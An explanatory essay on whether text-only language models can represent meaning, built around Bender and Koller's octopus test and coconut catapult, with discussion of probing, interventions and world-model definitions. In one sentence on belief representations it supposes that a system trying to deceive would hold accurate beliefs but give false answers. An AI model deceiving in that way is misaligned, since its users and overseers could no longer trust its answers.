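# Can language models represent the world of the coconut catapult?

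## The coconut catapult and the question it raises

The coconut catapult is an imaginary device from a thought experiment about language and computers. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means (NLU stands for natural language understanding). In their story, a castaway invents a catapult and sends the building instructions to a reader who has studied many messages but has never encountered a coconut or a rope. Bender and Koller held that this reader could not build the catapult and that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are in the same position, a claim researchers have debated ever since.

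A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, outlines the usual design in his lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024). The model assigns each word of the input a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers recomputes these vectors, mixing in information from the surrounding words. The model then uses the last word's final vector to compute a probability for every word that might follow. To produce a whole paragraph, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a large body of existing writing.

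Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. Many recent chatbots also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so their argument does not straightforwardly apply to these chatbots.

### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. Each finds a telegraph that earlier visitors left behind. The telegraphs are connected by an underwater cable, and A and B start typing messages to each other. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O cannot visit or see the islands and at first knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict with great accuracy how B will answer each of A's messages. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and guesses that they are roughly interchangeable.

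Then O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O now has to pass for B, which Bender and Koller describe as a weak form of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine try to pass for a person in typed conversation. The test is weak because A has no reason to suspect that B isn't the one answering.

O does well for a while. Much of what the islanders send each other is small talk about their days, and Bender and Koller concede that O could probably keep that up. Such messages serve a social purpose and have to be coherent, but they don't have to match anything in particular on either island.

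Next, A invents a coconut catapult and sends B detailed instructions, asking how B got on with building one and what might improve it. Even if O could build things underwater, it could not build the catapult, because it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But it can copy how B answered similar-looking messages. B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that A supplies the meaning herself, because people who write English sentences normally mean something by them and she assumes that her correspondent does too.

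The octopus, O, can get by with praise when responding to the catapult, but not when an angry bear is chasing A. She grabs a couple of sticks and begs B for a way to turn them into a weapon, and O has nothing useful to offer. A would discover the deception at this point if the bear did not reach her first.

Bender and Koller say that the task requires mapping words accurately onto real things and add, in parentheses, that it also requires reasoning and creative problem solving. This second requirement matters more than its placement suggests, because a bad answer about the bear could come from not knowing what a stick is or just from being poor at improvising weapons, as many people who are familiar with sticks are.

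### Form, meaning and communicative intent

The story illustrates an argument that rests on a few definitions. *Form* is any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth. *Communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to convey with a form, and it is about something outside language. That something can be physical (a window the speaker wants open), abstract (the balance of a bank account), or imaginary. *Meaning* is the relation between form and intent. Bender and Koller write it as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where each pair (e, i) joins an expression e to an intent i that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding is the process of getting from e to i.

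They separate intent from *standing meaning*, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same from one use to the next. One speaker may say "The window is open" to get the window shut and another to explain how the cat got out, but the standing meaning is the same. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs the expressions of a language such as English with their standing meanings s. A listener recovers s from the words, then uses what she knows about the speaker and the circumstances to guess at the intent i.

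Bender and Koller argue that a text-only model has no examples of the pairs that make up M, because its training data contain only expressions, not intents or the objects they could be about. They say more text would make no difference, since the octopus can listen in for as long as it likes.

Experiments have little to contribute to this argument, because anyone who defines meaning as a link to something outside text, and then describes a system that has only text, can reach the conclusion by reasoning alone. But Bender and Koller also answer objections, and one of their answers commits them to a further claim. The objection is that a model's vectors seem to capture some meaning, because words with similar meanings get similar vectors. They reply that similarity is only a weak reflection of meaning. They say the vectors are not standing meanings, because they lack an interpretation, and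 are not communicative intents either, "being insufficient to e.g. correctly build a coconut catapult".

That clause makes the thought experiment testable. It specifies something the vectors supposedly cannot support, and researchers can investigate whether a model's internal state contains a description good enough to build the device from.

Bender and Koller never say how the catapult works, so whoever runs the test has to supply a design. A language model also has no hands, so "build" has to mean something like writing correct assembly steps or predicting what a change to the design would do. This substitution seems fair, because Bender and Koller grant the octopus a hypothetical underwater workshop and still expect it to fail. It does leave out one ability they say the octopus lacks, which is picking out the actual coconut from a row of physical objects.

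### The GPT-2 trials

Bender and Koller tested the bear example on a real model. In December 2019 they gave A's plea to a public demonstration of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-2's developers had claimed that the model could perform tasks if the prompt imitated how the task might appear in its training text. So Bender and Koller wrote a longer prompt, in which a man called Robinson cries for help and a survivalist begins to tell him what to do. They ran it on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and printed the first five completions.

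None of the five responses would have helped. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick, running to the store and fetching a gun. Another also starts with a gun and a return to civilization. In a third, the survivalist tells Robinson to hold the sticks over his head, after which his heart will stop and he will feel no fear. The fourth offers an encouraging hashtag and then turns into a news item about a small grizzly that wildlife officers took to a medical center. In the last, the survivalist tells Robinson to strap the sticks to his chest and run. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities tend to appear in text alongside bears and sticks, but did not know the meaning of the prompt or of its own sentences.

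They were fair to the model in trying several characters, of which Robinson and the survivalist gave the best results. With Crocodile Dundee as the adviser, the advice was to hug the bear and die. Still, five samples from one model can illustrate an argument but are hardly enough to support it, and the model was soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, a month before the paper appeared at its conference. According to an oral history of the field by Quanta Magazine (2025), GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts recalls there that he repeatedly tried to expose it with logic questions and finally had to tell his group that it was more than a party trick.

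Bender and Koller's second trial came with a prediction that has since failed. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" and in five attempts never got eight. They wrote that arithmetic of this kind was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that language models have since learned to add, and cites work on teaching addition to small models. He thinks Bender and Koller did not allow enough for a learner's built-in preferences, such as a preference for simple explanations, which can lead it from the data to a model of whatever the data describe. The failed prediction does not refute the claim about the catapult, because arithmetic is much more regular than the behaviour of ropes and coconuts, but it does give some reason not to accept that claim on the argument alone.

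### How the catapult became a research question

Bender told Quanta Magazine that the paper grew out of arguments on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand. Koller suggested writing a peer-reviewed version to end the argument, but "It did not put an end to it," Bender said. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, answered with a paper-length blog post, and many other replies followed. Bender has not changed her mind. In a later public debate, described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, she argued that language models do not understand, and in 2025 she called the field's shift towards chatbots a dead end.

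In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) presented evidence that two language models, BART and T5, internally track the changing states of objects in simple texts. They called this an empirical response to Bender and Koller, but claimed only that the models represent meaning in a "narrow sense". They acknowledged that the situations they had studied were extremely simple, "featuring just a handful of objects", whereas thought experiments such as the coconut catapult "involve far richer worlds and more complex interactions". They left to future work the question of whether models of the time could learn to represent those worlds.

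The question remains, but the models current in 2021 were small. The versions of BART and T5 examined then had 139 million and 220 million parameters, fewer than the version of GPT-2 that recommended running to the store.

### Reference, representation and use

People who ask whether a model understands the catapult may be asking different questions. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that the answer to whether models understand in general depends on how one reads the question and its terms. There are at least three questions here, and answering one does not settle the others.

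One question is whether the model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts at all. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could be produced. Ants crawling through sand could trace it by accident, in which case the marks would mean nothing. Or Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and a mistaken one, could send it as a text message. Luke's claim is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but it is still about Peano. Luke can refer to Peano without any substantial true information about him because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

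This is externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model learns from has the same kind of history, so the model's words could refer to coconuts even though the model has had no contact with them. They leave open whether a model counts as a member of the language community, and so whether its words do refer.

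*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to the philosopher Saul Kripke, speakers must intend to defer to others to borrow a word's referent from them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks whether the human way of referring is the only one.

The outcome matters little for the catapult, though. Mandelkern and Linzen borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when he says "elm". In the same way, a person can refer to catapults without having any idea how to make one. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and they note that Bender and Koller were concerned with a broader notion of meaning than reference and with whether a model can *learn* the relation between words and the world.

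A separate question is whether the model represents the situation that a text describes. Li and colleagues give the example of a room with a chest containing a key. The text continues, "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although the sentence does not mention it. A story in which someone then takes an apple out of the chest would make no sense. They define a situation, or *world state*, as a complete specification of the properties and relations of every entity in it. A model represents the situation in this sense if something in its vectors corresponds to the chest being empty and the key being in your hands.

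Fluent text is weak evidence that a language model represents the world it describes. In his lecture, Andreas recalls an old test passage in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny tells her not to, because he already has one. In 2020, GPT-3 continued Penny's speech with "He will get a top", after which Janet announced that she would get Jack a top. The continuation was on topic and gave the next line to the right speaker, but it didn't fit the fact that Jack already had a top. Andreas adds that later models get this passage right.

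The remaining question is whether the representation is good enough to use. Andreas points out that anything with an accurate picture of a situation could use it to simulate what can happen next. A later Quanta Magazine article on "world models" describes the same goal for AI systems in general. The system would have an internal model of its environment, where it could test predictions and decisions before acting on them.

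A model can represent how a catapult is built without being able to predict how it will behave. Suppose the instructions call for a long branch as the throwing arm, a rope that holds it down against a bent sapling, and half a shell at the end to carry the coconut. A model might record all of this correctly, down to which knot is on which branch, and still fail to work out that the frame will tip over when the arm swings, or that a wet rope will stretch and spoil the throw. A list of parts and their connections is enough to answer "What is the rope tied to?", but A asked B to suggest improvements, which requires B to know what the catapult would do if she built it differently.

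## What would count as evidence

Testing a model on the catapult requires a concrete design, and a simple one has eight parts. The base is a heavy log frame that lies on the sand, and an upright post stands on it. The pivot is a peg through the top of the post. The arm is a stiff pole that turns on the pivot, with half a metre on one side and two metres on the other. The counterweight is a net holding 40 kilograms of stones, which hangs from the short end. The cup is half a shell at the long end, and the coconut sits in it. A rope ties the long end to the base until someone releases it.

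| Part | Properties that matter | Joined to | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | heavy, rigid | upright, rope | stays put |
| Upright | tall, rigid | base, pivot | stays put |
| Pivot | smooth, strong | upright, arm | stays put while the arm turns on it |
| Arm | stiff, longer on one side | pivot, cup, counterweight, rope | long end rises, short end drops |
| Cup | open at the top | arm, coconut | rises with the arm |
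| Rope | flexible, can pull but not push | arm, base | comes loose |
| Counterweight | 40 kg | arm | falls |
| Coconut | loose in the cup | cup | rises, then flies out |

The parts, their properties and their connections make up the world state. A usable representation of it has to support the prediction in the last column, as well as predictions about altered designs. If we ignore the arm's weight, the turning effect of the stones (mass times distance from the pivot) is 40 × 0.5 = 20, against 2 × 2 = 4 for a coconut and cup that together weigh two kilograms. With only five kilograms of stones, it would be 2.5 against 4, and the arm would stay down after release. With the pivot in the middle of the arm, the coconut would rise only as fast as the stones fall, instead of four times as fast.

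### Right answers and wrong answers

If a model is given the description and correctly predicts that releasing the rope throws the coconut, its answer could have come from any encyclopedia article on medieval siege engines. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss an extreme version of this problem, which the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Block's machine, now usually called Blockhead, stores a prepared answer to every question a judge might ask. It sounds exactly like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent, because it only looks up answers. Millière and Buckner think language models do more than this, but they recommend treating Blockhead as the default explanation and looking for evidence against it.

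A lookup table for catapults would have to be very large. Eight parts form 28 pairs, and if each pair can be joined or not, there are more than 268 million patterns of connection, even if the weights stay fixed. Correct answers about many newly invented devices would therefore make pure lookup implausible, but they would not rule out rougher shortcuts, such as naming whichever object the text mentions nearest to the word "rope".

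Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model's output depends on other things besides what it represents as true. A system trying to deceive would benefit from accurate beliefs but give false answers. The way a model processes text can also cause errors. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-3 processed 940 as one unit and 941 as two, which helps explain why language models can struggle with arithmetic. A model could compare the weights incorrectly for a reason like this while representing every knot correctly.

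A wrong answer can also be a sign of a representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb. BERT would then represent parts of speech but get this one wrong. A model that represented the rope as being on the short end of the catapult's arm would predict that the arm swings up as soon as the stones go on, because nothing would hold the long end down. A model with no representation of the device would be unlikely to make such a specific mistake repeatedly.

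### Probes and their controls

Since a model's answers leave so much open, many researchers look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from a model's vectors. For the catapult, a researcher could write several thousand descriptions, half with the rope on the long end of the arm and half with it on the short end. She runs the model on each description, saves the vectors from one layer, and trains the probe to predict the rope's position from those vectors alone. Then she tests the probe on new descriptions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses f_l(x) for the model's vectors at layer l for a text x, and g for the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a property z, here the position of the rope.

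A high probe score shows that the model's vectors carry the fact, but the text carried it too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. A powerful probe might therefore derive the fact even if the model never did. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how this could happen with a model trained on the board game Othello, where a probe could recover the list of moves and compute the board position from it. A catapult probe could likewise recover the sentences and derive the fact from them.

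For this reason many researchers use simple probes. The most common kind, a linear probe, only multiplies the numbers in a vector by fixed weights and adds up the results. Researchers also compare the probe's score with controls, such as the score of the same probe trained on an untrained copy of the model, whose parameters are random. Belinkov reports that even random features contain a good deal of information that a probe can decode, so only the margin over the untrained copy reflects what the model learned.

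Another control uses labels unrelated to the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing them. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real tags and 92.8 percent on the random ones, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the larger probe's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

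*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internals of AI systems, still recommends this comparison, but the comparison has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48 percent on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, not the vectors.

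Random tags for each word would not suit the catapult, because "rope" appears in every description and its label depends on the rest of the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more suitable control. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before its answer, will lead to success. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. For the catapult, researchers could shuffle labels among descriptions that mention the rope at the same point.

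None of these controls will catch a probe that relies on something that merely correlates with the fact. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to detect, with over 80 percent accuracy on common facts, whether a model took a statement to be true. The test statements had included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". Once the researchers added negations, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. A catapult probe should therefore also be tested on sentences such as "Nobody tied the rope to the short end."

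If a probe passes all this, training has probably put the fact into the vectors in a form that is easy to read. But the model may not use it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property was useless for the task, and probes could still learn to read that property from the models' vectors.

### Interventions

To find out whether a model uses what a probe has found, researchers change the model's internal activity and see whether its output changes to match. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give an example from 2017. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the unit at zero and positive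 text when they fixed it at one.

A researcher could give the model the standard description of the catapult and edit its vectors until the probe reads "short end" for the rope. Asking the model where the rope is tied would be a weak test, because the edit might only swap the words the model is about to produce. A better test would be to ask what happens when someone loads the stones. The text never mentions the arm swinging up at that moment, so if the model predicts it after the edit, the change must have affected its reasoning about the device.

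The edit also has to leave everything else unchanged. Harding explains that this is difficult because one vector can carry information about several properties, so removing one may damage others. If editing the rope's position also scrambles the weight of the stones, a changed answer shows only that the edit broke something. A sensible precaution is to ask questions the edit should not affect, such as what the cup is made of.

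A successful intervention shows that the activity the researcher edited helps to produce the answer, but not that the model relies on that activity generally. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider it possible that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb.

### Coherence

Another approach is to ask a model many questions about the same device and check whether any possible device fits all the answers. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also accept "the dog is to the left of the cup". If a model answers that the rope and the cup are both on the long end of the arm, and later that the rope holds down the end opposite the cup, no device fits both answers, even if each sounds plausible.

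A researcher can test a model's coherence without knowing the right answers. Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the number must be even or odd. Similarly, a researcher with no idea how far the coconut will fly can spot a contradiction if a model's answers include the claims that adding stones lengthens the throw and that removing them lengthens it.

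*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two histories lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after only one of them, and the model should get that difference right. The catapult is the same device whether the cup or the rope is fitted first, so the model's later answers should be the same for both orders. Two descriptions that differ by one knot should get different answers to some questions.

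The choice of questions matters a great deal. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, and any column with room left is a legal move. If the columns were 1,000 discs high, a program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of states. Many questions about the catapult are similarly easy. "Is the coconut in the cup?" has the same answer before release whether or not the machine works, so a test needs questions about what happens after release.

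A model might also ignore A's instructions and coherently describe a standard siege engine from memory. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that a probe for a model's beliefs could give consistent results while tracking what most Westerners believe rather than what the model takes to be true. A coherence test therefore has to include details that distinguish A's catapult from the usual kind.

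### Unfamiliar arrangements and longer lists of parts

One test is to rearrange the device so that the usual answer becomes wrong. If the rope is on the short end, for example, "the coconut flies when you let go of the rope" is false, because the coconut has already left by then.

Vafa and colleagues ran a comparable test by training transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn in directions from Manhattan taxi rides. The street map had 4,580 intersections. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and the models usually found the shortest route between two points. Their internal states also seemed to encode the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' predictions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models performed much worse when the researchers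 introduced detours.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a similar result in physics. A model trained on orbits accurately predicted the paths of planets, but when the researchers tested how it extrapolated to forces from a small amount of data, it produced a nonsensical law. Both experiments used models trained for a narrow purpose, so they provide little evidence about chatbots, but they show that accurate predictions are not proof that a model has learned the underlying rules.

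Success on rearranged devices is strong evidence against memorization, provided the arrangement is new to the model and not just to the researcher. A model could still succeed with a few separate rules, such as "heavy things fall" and "a rope stops things moving away". If it had enough of these rules, and they worked together on every arrangement, it would be hard to say what more it would need to represent the device.

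More parts make shortcuts harder. Going from eight parts to sixteen raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120 and, if only one attachment counts as correct, cuts the chance of guessing what the rope is tied to from one in seven to one in fifteen. Steady accuracy as the list grows suggests that the model keeps track of which part belongs where. But if a question depends on only one sentence, the model can answer from that sentence alone, so the questions should follow chains of connected parts, such as from the rope to the arm to the coconut. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, since even people who understand catapults lose track of long lists of parts.

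### Definitions of a world model

How much of this a model has to pass depends on what "world model" means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a definition based on probes. They start with a world W, a process α that turns the world into data X, and a network that computes internal activity Z from X and then an output Y. The network contains a world model M if two simple functions exist, φ from the world to M and g from the internal activity to M, such that

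φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

where f₁ is the part of the network that turns X into Z. For the catapult, M could be the list of which parts are joined. Going from W to M by φ means inspecting the device and writing the list. The other route is to describe the device in words, run the model on the description and read the list from its vectors with a linear probe. The definition asks that both routes give the same list, at least approximately.

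This would be too easy to satisfy without further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could get M directly from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some geography, so finding geography in a model's vectors does not prove that the model learned it. A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could get M from the output. If researchers had trained the model to print a list of connections, finding that list inside it would not be surprising. A world model is *causal* if M determines some aspect of the output, which interventions test. It is *local* if all this holds only for some situations, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect is the most we can expect from a general-purpose system.

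They also deliberately leave out the ability to simulate the results of actions, so a model could have a world model of the catapult, by their definition, without being able to predict what happens when someone lets go of the rope. This omission makes the definition easier to test, but the definition then covers only the first half of what A needs from B. Others doubt that even simulation would be enough. *Beyond World Models* (2025) asks whether a model that tracks both states and the transitions between them would have human-like understanding.

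Vafa and colleagues count a model as having recovered a world if it allows exactly the sequences that the world allows. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also object to this standard, because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table, and they see no point in calling that a model of the game. This dispute matters less for the catapult, because a table covering every device would be impossibly large and no language model's behaviour is close to perfect.

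The philosopher Harding proposes another standard. On her account, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. She includes the last condition because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that calling something a misrepresentation explains nothing by itself, and that tying representation to a particular task makes explanations less general.

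Herrmann and Levinstein set conditions for something closer to belief. The representation has to be coherent, accurate on questions where one would expect the model to be right, and used in producing the output. It also has to be uniform, meaning that the same method of reading it works across subjects. For example, a probe trained on descriptions of tents and rafts should be able to read the connections in a catapult. They cite weak evidence that current models lack this uniformity: the direction in a model's vectors that marks a statement as true can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

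Uniformity is a demanding condition, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they include it partly for the researcher's convenience. A model might store the connections of a catapult differently from those of a tent and still build either one. A needs the narrower condition that B's answers about where the rope goes and why the throw fell short draw on the same record of the device. Harding's criteria do not guarantee this, because a model could satisfy them using different activity for each task.

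## Arguments about what text alone can teach

If Bender and Koller are right, nobody needs to run such tests on a text-only model, because its failure follows from the kind of data it learned from. They never number the steps of their argument, but it comes to this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and intents are about things outside language.
2. A text-only model's training data contain expressions and nothing else.
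3. Expressions alone carry too little information for a learner to work out the relation.
4. Therefore a text-only model does not learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's argument depends mostly on the claim that expressions carry too little information, though some critics reject their definition of meaning. They support the claim with two thought experiments besides the octopus. In one, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never sees what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to run one. In the other, a model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are ridiculous, and argue that this is because the training data lack something the task requires.

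They also appeal to research finding that Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and that infants in English-speaking homes can pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television or radio. But television has pictures, so the children who watched it had more than form to learn from and still didn't learn. The findings suggest that children need other people to learn a language, but they are weak evidence about how much information a text contains.

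### More text, and text with answers in it

Bender and Koller answer the objection that the amount of text is enormous by pointing out that the octopus can listen indefinitely. They also argue that people constantly say new things, so without learning meaning, the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

An octopus with a lookup table couldn't answer an endless supply of possible messages, but one that finds a rule might. The method for adding two numbers on paper takes a few lines to write down and works for infinitely many sums. The dispute is over whether text contains enough for a learner to find comparable rules about ropes and levers, and the number of possible messages doesn't settle that.

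Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, object that the octopus has too little text to learn from. They agree that a model that learns only from A and B could not go beyond what A and B talk about. But if the octopus had also tapped the transatlantic Internet cable and read the world's web traffic for 20 years, they ask whether it would be unrealistic to expect a reasonably creative suggestion about the sticks and the bear. They concede that this octopus still could not recognize a bear.

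The important difference between A and B's messages and web text is the kind of text. A and B both know what a rope is, so they have no reason to explain it to each other, whereas the web has knot-tying guides, physics homework and complaints about failed catapults. Bender and Koller are right that even a vast amount of extra small talk would add little, but that doesn't show that the rest of the web would add little too.

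Bender and Koller's more important concession is that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from the unit tests that come with much of the code on GitHub. These are short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right output for a given input. Bender and Koller say the same of datasets that label pairs of texts, for example as "entailed", and perhaps of "tl;dr", which people on the Internet write before a summary. In their view such data contain partial grounding, so a model that learns from them has learned from more than form. But they insist that a developer must first equip the learner to identify and interpret unit tests.

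Much of the argument depends on whether a model has to be told which lines of text report a result. If it does, Bender and Koller can keep their conclusion. But ordinary web text is full of questions followed by answers and instructions followed by reports of what happened. If a model can use these patterns to work out which lines report a result, web text is not pure form in Bender and Koller's sense, and their argument applies to a kind of data that hardly anyone uses.

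### What the octopus test can show

In *To Dissect an Octopus*, an early reply published as a blog post, Michael (2020) reads the octopus story as an illustration, not a diagnostic test. Bender and Koller claim that a text-only system would fail *some* sufficiently sensitive test, but they don't say which. Bender said in the conference chat that the story was meant to show what the octopus's input lacks. Koller agreed there that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form.

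Michael finds this certainty odd. The test only asks for text, so he sees no reason why the octopus could not, in principle, learn exactly how B's replies depend on A's messages. He also thinks the claim is too weak for either side to persuade the other with evidence. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 some of the original prompts. It got the sums right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Michael does not count this against Bender and Koller, because roughly recalling what the National Park Service tells hikers has little to do with B's ability to handle something new.

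But one can say something similar about any success. In 2015 someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to propose a common-sense test called the Winograd Schema Challenge, what to conclude if a statistical system passed it. She said that it would not be the test they had thought it was. Systems later scored over 90 percent on it while still failing other tests of meaning, which supports her answer, but Michael notes that anyone who always answers this way has closed themselves off to evidence. Bender and Koller come close to this when they discuss translation. They say that accurate translation by models trained on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. Settling on a design and a list of questions beforehand, as with the eight-part catapult, makes it harder for either side to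 explain away the result.

Michael is just as wary of treating failures as evidence. When researchers asked BERT to fill the gap in "A robin is not a ___", its top two guesses were "robin" and "bird". But BERT's training rewards it for guessing the word a writer used, not for making true statements, and writers tend to mention what is unusual. They probably write about pigs flying more often than pigs walking, for example. Michael says that even a model that had reconstructed a human being atom for atom would fail a test of whether its predicted text was factual. The same objection applies to the GPT-2 trials, because a survivalist who tells Robinson to run to the store may be a plausible character in the sort of story that people post online.

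### Meaning as a network of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the definition. They use the example of a postage stamp, which could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so the set of stamps can't fix the concept. They suggest that a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. This is *conceptual role theory*, on which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. On this view, "rope" means what it does partly because ropes tie things, pull, fray and go slack. An octopus that has learned these relations has much of the meaning but lacks some of it, such as what a rope looks like. Similarly, people used the word "water" before they knew its chemical composition.

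Some of their examples don't count against the octopus test. They say the test assumes that reference determines meaning, and object that people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion", which doesn't exist. But Bender and Koller's definition of meaning allows for intents about imaginary things.

Piantadosi and Hill's account of how text could carry conceptual roles is more useful. People's thoughts produced the text, so a learner might be able to infer the thoughts from it, as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They cite a result from dynamical systems showing that a record of a single changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system that moves in several dimensions. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Although it was never shown a zinc ion, it often correctly predicts how the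 parts of a protein are arranged around the place where one belongs.

Guerzhoy compares the octopus to the early astronomers, who watched lights in the sky without knowing what made them move. They could fit the data with the wrong theory by adding epicycles, circles that ride on other circles. The octopus would likewise have a practically infinite number of theories about what A and B were discussing unless it preferred simple ones. It can't run experiments, but Johannes Kepler also relied largely on someone else's observations when he worked out the shape of the planets' orbits.

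The comparison is imperfect because the astronomers knew that their figures were positions in the sky, whereas nobody has told the octopus that "rope" refers to ropes. It could correctly work out how "rope" relates to "pull" and "tie" without being able to connect any of these words to the objects on the beach. Piantadosi and Hill would call that knowledge a good part of meaning, but Bender and Koller would not.

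This is partly a dispute about the word "understanding". Sahlgren and Carlsson call the assumption that understanding is a single thing the "singleton fallacy". They distinguish between knowing how words fit together, identifying the things they stand for, grasping what a speaker wants, and being able to do what the words describe. Suppose someone carrying a heavy load towards a door calls out "Door!" A bystander who replies "Yes, it is" knows the word but has missed the request. A's message about the catapult requires all four abilities. Only the first concerns the internal description of the device, and Sahlgren and Carlsson think a model can get that ability from text.

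### Structures that match the world

Critics of language models, as Millière and Buckner describe them, hold that without grounding, a system's internal states have meaning only for an outside interpreter. One possible reply is that a model's vectors represent the things its text is about if they are arranged in the same pattern as those things and the model itself uses that pattern. Williams (2025) examines this idea in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, using a 2021 study of colour words by Abdou and colleagues as one example. In that study, three models trained on text responded in similar ways to the names of similar colours, and the pattern of their responses matched a standard three-dimensional map of colour to a modest but statistically significant degree.

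Williams argues that a match between internal and outside structure counts as representation only if the system *exploits* it, because matches are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the frog does not represent asteroids. Exploiting a match means that the system's processing is sensitive to the internal structure, and that its success at some task depends on how closely that structure matches the outside one.

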